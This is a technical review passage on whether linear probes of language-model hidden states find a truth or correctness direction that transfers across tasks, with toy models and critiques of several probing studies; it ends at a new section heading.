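# Can better probing methods find a truth direction that language models share across tasks?

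## What a truth probe is and what transfer across tasks means

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and predicts whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own answer is right. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Probes could help because language models produce fluent falsehoods that often nobody has the time or knowledge to check. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes the hope that a sufficiently general internal representation of truth would allow reliable detection of falsehoods in any domain.

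The phrase "sufficiently general" matters because some tasks have no labelled answers. When a task does have them, anyone can train a probe on them, and it will usually work on more examples of the same kind. Without them, the probe has to be trained on another task, and it is useful only if it transfers.

### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In this model, a sentence of twenty tokens yields 640 vectors, and anyone building a probe has to choose which to use.

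Layers close to the input probably carry low-level properties of the text, and the last layer is mostly used to choose the next token, so many probes use a layer in between. In these models, the hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so most studies of statements use the last token, where the content of the whole statement is first available.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) justified that choice with an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and asked it to answer TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced individual hidden states with those from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto. Replacing the states at the claim's last word and the full stop after it moved the answer towards TRUE, so information about the whole claim seems to collect there.

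### The two standard linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the products. The weights form a vector w in the same space as h, and the score w·h measures how far h lies along w. This is why a vector that separates true from false statements, or correct from incorrect answers, is called a truth direction.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

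p(correct | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here b is a constant offset. With labels yᵢ = +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect examples, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write the quantity that training minimises as

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term grows when examples land on the wrong side of the boundary. The second term penalises large weights, which matters when there are several thousand weights and only a few thousand examples.

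The mean-difference direction is w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true examples and μ⁻ is the average hidden state of the false examples. Computing it requires no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing.

One might expect both recipes to give the same vector. They often don't, and a toy case with two-number hidden states shows why. Suppose truth shifts the hidden state by one unit along the first axis: true statements get (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0). Suppose also that a second feature, say the formality of the wording, varies independently of truth and moves the state along (1, 1). With three levels of formality the data look like this:

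| Formality | True statement | False statement | Scores along (1, 0): true, false | Scores along (1, −1): true, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | −1, −3 | 1, −1 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean-difference direction is the first axis, which is the direction along which truth shifts the states. It classifies badly because formality spreads both classes along that axis so much that they overlap. The direction (1, −1) is orthogonal to the formality feature, so it cancels formality and separates the classes perfectly. Logistic regression with a small penalty finds (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the truth shift.

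Marks and Tegmark prove more generally that, for Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with a shared covariance matrix C, logistic regression points along C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), the mean difference corrected for how the other features vary. This correction fits the training data, but the other features may vary differently in another dataset. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply it only to fresh examples from the training dataset and use the plain mean difference everywhere else.

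The toy case can be extended with a second task in which truth still shifts the hidden states along the first axis, but the interfering feature runs along (1, −1). The best classifier for this task is (1, 1), which is orthogonal to the first task's probe (cosine similarity 0), even though truth shifts the hidden states along the same axis in both tasks. Comparing probe weights is therefore not the same as comparing the underlying features, at least when the weights come from logistic regression.

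In real models too, a direction that classifies statements well may have little effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far this shifted the model's true-or-false output, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated the false statement like a true one. For probes trained on sentences about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two classified about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap almost vanished (0.58 against 0.55), so the smaller model's results are limited evidence of a general difference between the methods.

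### Measuring transfer

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance level, 1 is perfect, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks examples backwards. The table above gives nine pairs of a true and a false statement. Along (1, 0), the true statement scores higher in six pairs, ties in two and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Along (1, −1), it is 1. When the (1, −1) probe is applied to the second toy task, its AUROC drops to 6/9, or 0.67, while that of the plain mean difference stays at 0.78.

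AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "true" and "false". A probe can therefore rank the examples of a new task well, and so get a high AUROC, but still label most of them wrongly because all its scores have shifted up or down.

Cross-task transfer is a probe's performance on a task from which it saw no training examples. The simplest test trains a probe on one task and tests it on another. A leave-one-task-out test trains on all tasks but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each task. Joint training also pools the tasks but tests on new examples of those same tasks, so it doesn't measure cross-task transfer. Transfer and joint-training results are both naturally compared with those of a task-specific probe, which is trained and tested on a single task. A transferred AUROC of 0.70 is good if the task-specific probe reaches 0.72 but poor if it reaches 0.95.

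Studies differ in what they count as a different task. Some change only the topic and keep the sentence pattern, while others go from trivia to arithmetic, and both kinds of transfer are called "generalisation".

### Statement truth and answer correctness

Researchers also use the same terms for two different labels. Statement truth is a property of a text given to the model. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whichever model processes it. Answer correctness is a property of an answer the model generates, which the researcher labels by comparing it with a reference answer. Models err on different questions, so the same question can be labeled "correct" for one model and "incorrect" for another.

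This difference affects what a probe can detect. When a model generates its own answer, its hidden states may also reflect how hard the question was or how probable the chosen words were, and both tend to correlate with whether the answer is right. With statements, a careful experimenter can break these correlations. Marks and Tegmark did so with negated sentences, where the true version is often the less probable text. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of all countries.

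Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude question answering from what they mean by truth, so for them "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Yet Azizian and colleagues, in a survey of earlier work, describe them as having studied correct and incorrect answers. Poulis and colleagues classify the work more carefully, grouping their own study with Marks and Tegmark's as studies of input statements and placing Azizian and colleagues among those who study outputs. A result about the truth of input statements is at best indirect evidence about the correctness of outputs, and vice versa.

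### How the gap came to light

Early results were encouraging. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best of the five language-model layers they tried, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, against 50% for guessing. The same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%, so the wording alone was not enough to tell true sentences from false ones.

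That was transfer across fairly similar topics. For five of the six, the true sentences came from tables of facts, and the false ones were made by swapping in a value from another row. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself, the probe's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. AUROC held up better, at 0.66 to 0.76. The probe's scores had shifted upward relative to the threshold, so it labelled about 70% of the sentences true, although people had judged only 49% to be true. Resetting the threshold on some of the sentences raised accuracy to 71% at the best layer, but that requires labels from the new domain.

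Marks and Tegmark tested transfer between less similar topics, using cleaner data made up of simple, uncontroversial statements written to fixed templates. Linear probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in both the 13B and the 70B model. Wording can't easily explain this, because the two sets of statements share very little on the surface. Text probability alone doesn't explain it either, since probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the true/false sets.

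Marks and Tegmark reported several of the result's limits. Transfer was weaker in the 7B model and depended on the choice of training set, and probes trained only on affirmative sentences did poorly on sentences containing "not". The statements they used were also so plain that being true coincided with being widely believed.

A shared truth feature might form because it helps a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, and false next to false, so separating the two helps the model predict what follows. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. This is a reason to expect a feature for the truth of factual claims in a text. It is much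 less clear that the same pressure would produce a feature for whether the model's own arithmetic is correct.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes for answer correctness transfer across a wider range of tasks. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, and ten datasets covering trivia, film roles, questions that need several facts, questions with a supporting text, pronoun resolution, inference between sentences, arithmetic and the sentiment of film reviews. The models answered freely, mostly in full sentences. The probe was logistic regression, and most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples.

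They first found that the signal peaks at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and that a probe at the end of the response misses part of it. The values below are AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset. The baseline is the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token) among the answer tokens and requires no training.

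| Dataset | Logit baseline | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Math (arithmetic) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Winobias (pronouns) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| NLI (sentence inference) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Task-specific probes work well. Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on every other. Most scores were above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely beat the logit baseline, a score that anyone can compute from the model's output. The exceptions were transfers between tasks that require similar skills, either recall of facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA, film roles) or common sense (Winobias, Winogrande, NLI). Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms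 rather than a universal one.

Orgad and colleagues scored their probes in ways that favoured transfer, which makes their negative result stronger than it first appears. They counted the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards at 0.30 was scored as 0.70, and no score could fall below 0.5. They also used the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, and choosing these requires labelled examples from that dataset.

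But Orgad and colleagues' interpretation goes further than their data. A transferred probe can perform only as well as the logit baseline and still measure something different. On the common-sense tasks, the baseline performs close to chance, so probes that transferred among those tasks were probably not relying on output confidence. More importantly, each probe was trained on a single dataset. Training only on trivia does not favor a general correctness feature over one that works only for trivia. Orgad and colleagues themselves suggest more diverse training data as a remedy.

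### Three claims to keep apart

Better probing methods could succeed in different senses, and papers slide easily from one to another.

1. **One probe can fit many known tasks.** Joint training tests this, and it is the weakest of the claims. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for many unrelated features. If one feature marks correct trivia answers and stays constant on arithmetic, and another does the reverse, a probe that adds the two will handle both tasks and share nothing between them.

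2. **A probe works on an unseen task.** This takes a leave-one-task-out test, with the task-specific probe as the ceiling and a score from the model's output probabilities as the floor. It is what a user of the probe needs. The result still leaves open what the probe responds to, since confidence or the difficulty of the question could carry over just as well as correctness.

3. **The model has one feature for correctness.** This is a claim about the model, and no transfer score proves it alone. A probe may reach a new task through several partly overlapping features. Failure doesn't refute the claim either: in the toy case above, truth shifted the states along one axis in both tasks, and the best probe for one still did poorly on the other. The same caution applies to the finding by Azizian and colleagues that probes from different tasks are close to orthogonal.

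## Seven question-answering tasks: mixtures of tasks and mixtures of probes

Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset and suggested more varied training data as a remedy. Azizian and colleagues tried that remedy and several others on seven question-answering datasets. None produced a probe that worked as well on an unseen task as a task-specific probe. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models probably have several "geometries of truth", which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". The results are good evidence that these remedies fail for the models and tasks in the study. The evidence for the geometric explanation is weaker, because many of the measurements behind it could look much the same even if the tasks shared part of their signal.

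### The tasks, the models and the probes

The Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA datasets contain questions about general facts. TriviaQA and SQuAD also cover general topics, but their questions come with a supporting text. BioASQ has biology questions, SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K has more complex mathematical word problems.

Azizian and colleagues used three open models of up to 8 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini. Each model generated its own answers. Another language model compared every answer with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect, so the probes predict that model's judgments of correctness. Errors in those judgments would probably lower the scores of both task-specific and transferred probes.

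The probes were logistic regressions, with the weight penalty tuned on the training task. Their input was the hidden state at either the stop token, which ends the answer, or the token before it, taken from either the last layer or 75% of the model's depth. The main results use the stop token in Qwen's last layer, where the hidden state has 3,584 numbers. Azizian and colleagues report similar results for the other combinations.

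These may not be the best tokens or layers to probe. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens, and many other studies use layers nearer the middle. These experiments can't rule out that a shared feature is easier to read at those tokens or layers.

### Which tasks transferred to which

Azizian and colleagues trained one probe per dataset and tested it on all seven. Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. The biology and mathematics probes stayed isolated, and performance dropped a lot in most other combinations. This resembles the grouping by skill that Orgad and colleagues found with other models and mostly other datasets.

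Most pairs of probes had weights with a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, which has the expected sign but accounts for only 35% of the variance (0.59² = 0.35).

Azizian and colleagues give a p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ for this correlation, which is what one gets by treating the 42 ways to train on one of seven tasks and test on another as independent data points. The p-value overstates the evidence because these points aren't independent. The cosine is the same in both directions, so there are only 21 different cosines. Every task also appears in 12 of the 42 pairs, so one unusual task could affect the result a great deal.

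They also attribute the performance drops to the probes' low similarity, but a correlation can't show that one causes the other. For instance, if the hidden states for one task are noisy, its probe may have low cosine similarity with every other probe and also transfer badly, without the low similarity causing the bad transfer.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which push a model towards performing a task when researchers add them to its hidden states. Task identity alone explained 40–58% of the variance in how well these vectors transferred between prompt templates, and cosine similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points. Truth probes may behave differently, but an analysis of the seven tasks would also need to control for task identity.

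The choice of model may matter too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested correctness probes across three datasets without refitting them, and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. The Llama probes kept 81% of this margin on the other datasets, while the Gemma and Qwen probes on average did worse than the constant guess. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so some of these failures may come from shifted scores rather than a bad ranking. Still, the main results of Azizian and colleagues come from Qwen, and a failure in that model may not hold for every model family.

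### How orthogonal the directions are

"Below 0.5" is a much looser description than "orthogonal", and there are two natural reference points for judging it.

One baseline for the cosine between two probes is chance. The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.017 for d = 3,584. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) gives an average absolute cosine of 0.013 for random vectors in about 4,000 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 between two probes is therefore far larger than chance would produce.

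The standard is probably too strict, because hidden states don't vary equally in all directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in its data, out of 8,192. Random vectors confined to 100 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.3 would still be unusual but 0.1 would not. The paper uses a covariance-weighted cosine to account for the unequal variation.

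The other reference point is the cosine between two directions from the same task. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into halves with different question categories. The mean-difference directions of the two halves had an average cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.12 between different datasets. This supports the view that directions differ between tasks, since estimation noise alone would have lowered both numbers. But logistic regression weights are often less stable than mean-difference directions, so the probes of Azizian and colleagues may have a cosine below 0.85 even within a single task.

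Even a low cosine can leave room for useful transfer. Suppose that, in every task, the average correct and incorrect hidden states lie 3 units apart along that task's direction, and that individual states scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe whose cosine with the task's direction is c separates the average scores by 3c. With normally distributed noise, its AUROC is

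AUROC = Φ(3c/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two noisy scores. A task-specific probe has c = 1 and scores 0.98.

Suppose each task's direction combines a shared component with one of its own, so that the cosine between any two tasks' directions is the same. The last column of the table shows the results of adding the probes from six tasks and testing the sum on a seventh.

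| Cosine between tasks | AUROC of a probe from one other task | AUROC of the sum of six other tasks' probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The sum does better because the shared component adds up across the six probes, while their separate components point in different directions. At a cosine of 0.3, the directions are 73 degrees apart, yet the summed probe reaches 0.84 on a task it wasn't trained on. That is worse than 0.98, but higher than most readers would expect from "orthogonal" directions.

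Real hidden states are messier. The toy case in the previous section also showed that logistic regression probes can be orthogonal even when truth shifts the states in the same way in both tasks.

### Sparse probes and plots of the hidden states

Azizian and colleagues looked for further evidence by training sparse probes, replacing the penalty on squared weights with one on absolute weights, λ‖w‖₁, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The positions with nonzero weights are the probe's support. The sparse probes performed about as well as the ordinary ones, and the supports for different tasks were nearly disjoint. Most pairs of supports overlapped by less than 15%, although those for TriviaQA and NQ overlapped by more than 30%.

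Probes with disjoint supports can still use the same feature. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then produce identical scores and incur the same penalty, so training could select either one. A probe for trivia could use the first number and a probe for biology the second. Their supports would not overlap and their cosine would be 0, even though both probes use the same information. With a penalty on squared weights, training would select (½, ½) for both tasks, because this halves the penalty.

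Lee and colleagues found such instability in practice. They ranked neurons (single positions in the hidden state) by the weights of a sparse probe and repeated this on five overlapping training sets drawn from the same data. Only four of the top 20 neurons appeared in all five lists. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 15%, because appearing in all five lists is a stricter condition than overlap between two probes. But it does mean that we can't conclude much from low overlap between tasks without knowing the overlap within one task.

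Azizian and colleagues also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Most tasks formed separate clusters, though the three factual recall tasks mixed slightly. Correct and incorrect answers were less clearly separated than the tasks were. They suggest this clustering probably explains why probes don't transfer.

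The plots don't support that argument. If trivia and arithmetic occupied distant regions of activation space, but a correct answer shifted the hidden state by the same vector in both, a t-SNE plot would show two clusters. A probe trained on trivia could still rank arithmetic answers well. Its threshold would be wrong for arithmetic, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

A t-SNE plot can also hide a strong signal for correctness, because it mostly reflects the largest differences between points. In Lee and colleagues' data, the mean-difference direction accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states, but scores along it reach an average AUROC of 0.83.

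### Directions from multiple-choice answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, arrived at a similar conclusion with a different method. Their five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, did not generate answers. Instead, the researchers gave each model a question followed by one of the available answers and took the hidden state at the last token. For a question Q with correct answer A⁺ and K wrong answers w₁, …, w_K, they computed

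d = h(Q, A⁺) − (1/K) Σₖ h(Q, wₖ)

after scaling every hidden state to length 1. The average of d over about fifty questions gives the direction. It is a mean-difference direction in which each correct answer is compared with wrong answers to the same question, so whatever the question alone contributes largely cancels. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate with the highest score along this direction.

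Armstrong and colleagues computed directions for ARC-Challenge (science exam questions), biology questions from MMLU (a large set of exam questions) and TruthfulQA. In the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, all cosines between different tasks' directions were below about 0.15 in absolute value. In Llama-3.1-8B, none exceeded 0.10. The exceptions were Gemma-2-2B, with 0.30 between ARC and TruthfulQA and 0.25 between ARC and MMLU, and Qwen-2.5-7B, with 0.31 between ARC and MMLU.

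The next table shows how the directions performed on other tasks. Each value is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer that the model gives the highest length-adjusted probability.

| Test task | Source of the direction | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU biology | MMLU biology | 0.0 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
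| MMLU world history | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| MMLU chemistry | ARC | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU physics | ARC | +5.3 | −4.6 | −4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues infer that directions transfer within a type of task but not across types. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction brings small gains, while TruthfulQA's own direction adds around 40 points. Of the three models, Gemma has the highest cosine between the two directions and also gains the most from the ARC direction, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

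The MMLU results fit the geometric explanation less well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU directions are nearly orthogonal, yet the ARC direction raises accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 points. MMLU's own direction, which would usually set the upper limit for transfer, adds nothing there. Armstrong and colleagues estimated the MMLU directions from only 10 to 30 examples per subject and acknowledge that these examples were noisy. A badly estimated direction will have a low cosine with almost any other direction, so the low cosine here is little evidence that the model represents correctness on the two tasks separately.

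Similarity of topic doesn't explain the table very well. ARC consists of science questions, but in all three models its direction helped more with world history than with chemistry or physics. Many of the smaller differences could be chance, since Armstrong and colleagues treat only gains above roughly 8 points as statistically significant. The ARC direction also lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, by 11 to 27 points. But HellaSwag's own direction helped only one of the three models, so a probe trained on another task had little signal to find there.

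These experiments use answers supplied by a benchmark, whereas Azizian and colleagues used answers generated by the models. The two kinds of answers may not share a truth direction even on the same questions. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.10 between the mean-difference directions for supplied and generated answers. The direction from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.48 on generated ones, which is no better than chance.

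Armstrong and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they used their ARC direction to choose among five generated answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to the different answer format, which is plausible, but the task also changed.

### Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh

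The comparisons so far don't test whether a better training procedure could find a shared signal, because each probe learned from a single task. Training a probe on several tasks at once makes it less likely to rely on features that work on only one of them.

Azizian and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on six of the seven datasets at a time and tested each probe on the dataset left out. On all seven, the probe performed substantially worse than the task-specific probe. This is the most important result in their study for anyone who wants to use a probe on a task without labels.

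*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on three datasets together and testing on a held-out one raised the AUROC in all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 0.42 on SciQ (science questions) and 0.33 on CSQA (common-sense questions). The smallest gains, in a 3B Llama model, were 0.24 and 0.23.

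The two results are compatible because their baselines differ. *The Confidence Manifold* compares joint training with a probe trained on one very poor source, so part of the gain may come from adding a source closer to the target. Azizian and colleagues compare joint training with a probe trained on the target itself. Joint training can do much better than the first probe and still do much worse than the second.

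Six is also a small number of training tasks, especially since three of the seven datasets are closely related. With GSM8K left out, SVAMP is the only mathematical dataset in the mixture. The experiment shows that this much variety wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that more would fail. Other researchers have trained on over forty datasets.

### Combining finished probes

Joint training might also fail because it weights the tasks badly. Azizian and colleagues checked this by taking the six probes from the other tasks, w₁ to w₆, and looking for the best weighted sum:

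w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

Azizian and colleagues fitted the six weights α and a constant offset on the target task, so this test is easier to pass than a leave-one-task-out test. If the target's direction were a combination of the other six, the combined probe should match the task-specific probe. It did not, and they call this direct evidence of orthogonality.

The shortfall is evidence for a weaker claim, that part of the target task's direction lies outside the span of the other six. In the toy model with a cosine of 0.3 between tasks, all six probes are equally useful for the seventh task, so the best weighted sum is the plain sum. Its AUROC is 0.84, compared with 0.98 for the task-specific probe. This gap appears even though the tasks share a component, so the size of a shortfall matters more than whether there is one.

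Azizian and colleagues then compared training one probe on data from all seven tasks, this time including the target, with training a separate probe for each task and adding up the probes' parameters. The two methods performed about equally well, and both performed slightly worse than the task-specific probes.

They consider this equivalence striking. They argue that adding directions with much overlap would cause destructive interference, and that the sum's good performance therefore confirms that the directions are nearly orthogonal. But directions with positive overlap reinforce each other when added. The sum of seven identical probes, for example, points in the same direction as each probe, so it ranks answers exactly as each of them does. Interference arises when probes point in opposing directions, or when one probe picks up noise on another's task.

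The toy model makes this concrete. Take K tasks whose directions are all orthogonal, with a class separation of 3 along each task's own direction. The summed probe is w = u₁ + … + u_K, where each u is a direction of length 1. On any one of these tasks, the task's own direction supplies the full separation of 3. The other K − 1 directions supply only noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, its total variance along w is K, and

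AUROC = Φ(3/√(2K))

The noise may well be smaller along the other tasks' directions. A feature that marks errors in arithmetic, for example, might hardly vary while the model answers trivia questions. If the standard deviation along those directions is 0.3, the total variance falls from K to 1 + 0.09(K − 1).

| Number of tasks K | AUROC on each training task, noise 1 everywhere | AUROC on each training task, noise 0.3 along the other tasks' directions | AUROC on a new task |
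|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The summed probe is useless on the new task, because that task's direction is orthogonal to all the others. On the seven training tasks, the same probe scores 0.96 in the low-noise case, compared with 0.98 for a task-specific probe. Joint training on equal amounts of data from each task would find the same vector, because the tasks in this model are interchangeable. A joint probe can therefore perform well on its training tasks without containing any feature that they share.

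But a good joint probe doesn't rule out a shared feature, either. If the seven directions have pairwise cosines of 0.3 and the noise is 1 everywhere, the summed probe scores 0.91 on each training task, compared with 0.79 for orthogonal directions. Azizian and colleagues observed a summed probe that is nearly as good as the task-specific probes, which is consistent with either low-noise orthogonal directions or partly overlapping ones. Only the tests on a left-out task can distinguish between these explanations.

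### Sixteen gated networks

A single linear probe has to use the same direction for every input. A more flexible probe could distinguish between kinds of question and use a different rule for each. Azizian and colleagues built such a probe, modelled on mixture-of-experts networks. It has 16 "experts", each a small two-layer neural network that takes the hidden state as input. A gating layer takes the same hidden state and selects which experts to use. Training fits the gate and the experts together.

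They trained this mixture on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, searching over the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the strength of an auxiliary term for the gate. Because the choice of these settings can easily distort a transfer result, they selected them in two ways. The fair method used the settings that worked best on validation data from the six training tasks. The other used those that worked best on the target task, which requires labels for that task.

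Both versions performed worse than the linear task-specific probe. Overall, the mixture did about as well as a plain linear probe trained on the same six tasks. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the shortfall, at least within the range of settings searched, because the mixture still fell short when its settings were chosen on the target task.

Azizian and colleagues take the similar results of the simple and complex probes as a sign that orthogonal geometries limit transfer between tasks. The results also fit a simpler explanation. The gate learns to sort inputs using examples from six tasks and gets no training on the seventh. If the new task's hidden states lie in a separate region, as the t-SNE plots suggest, the gate's choice of expert there is largely arbitrary. More flexibility helps a probe fit the tasks it was trained on, but it doesn't push training any further toward features that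 would carry over to a new one.

### Stricter thresholds

Since no probe transferred reliably, Azizian and colleagues asked whether a cautious threshold could at least limit the errors. They again trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, aiming for a false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted as correct) of at most 30%. With its default threshold, the probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of correct ones. Conformal prediction sets the threshold on labelled calibration examples so that the error rate stays below the target, provided that new examples resemble the calibration data. This lowered the average false positive rate to 25%, with 56% of correct answers accepted, but the 80th percentile of the false positive rate was still 47%. A variant designed for several tasks lowered the average to 9% and the 80th percentile to 23%, but it accepted only 24%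 of correct answers. The probes accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, so they did carry some information to the unseen tasks, but so little that keeping errors under control meant rejecting three quarters of the correct answers.

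## Training one linear probe on more than forty datasets

Six training tasks may be too few to find a shared truth direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on 41 datasets and reached about 70% accuracy on types of task absent from the training data. They read this as support for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single flat boundary in activation space that separates correct from incorrect text whatever the task.

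The study is good evidence that varied training data help. It is weaker evidence that the shared signal is truth, because many of its false examples also differ from the true ones in other ways. In the two chat models tested, the probes outperformed the simpler method of asking the model by only a few points, if at all.

### The split, the inputs and the three settings

Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 tasks, where a task is a group of similar datasets. They trained on 14 tasks with 41 datasets, including sentiment analysis, news topics, paraphrases, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, fact checking and arithmetic. They kept three tasks with eight datasets for testing:

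- short answers to questions without a supporting text (NQ, TriviaQA, SciQ)
- news summaries (XSum, CNN/Daily Mail)
- sentence completion (Story Cloze, HellaSwag and CoPA, a test of causes and effects)

Each example is a text with the answer already filled in, and the probe uses the model's activations at the last token. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Most experiments used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, and some used LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B. All three models are from 2023.

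The probe takes the outputs of several attention heads as input, rather than an ordinary hidden state. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. Liu and colleagues first trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 heads, using the pooled training data. For each of the 41 datasets, they picked the heads whose probes did best on that dataset's validation examples; one or two per dataset usually worked best. They then joined the selected heads' outputs into one vector and trained the final probe on it. With one head per dataset and no duplicates, this vector has 41 × 128 = 5,248 numbers. Probes on attention heads beat probes on ordinary hidden states by at least 3 percentage points.

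The probe receives the best head for each dataset, which makes it especially easy to fit the training tasks without a shared feature. The unseen tasks are still a fair test, because Liu and colleagues tuned the number of heads only on the training tasks.

The study compared three settings. In the cross-task setting, the probe trains only on the 14 training tasks. The cross-domain setting adds the other datasets from the test task, such as NQ and SciQ when the test dataset is TriviaQA. The in-domain setting also adds training examples from the test dataset itself. Since the in-domain probe trains on all of this data jointly, the study has no probe trained on the test dataset alone.

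### From one dataset to forty-one

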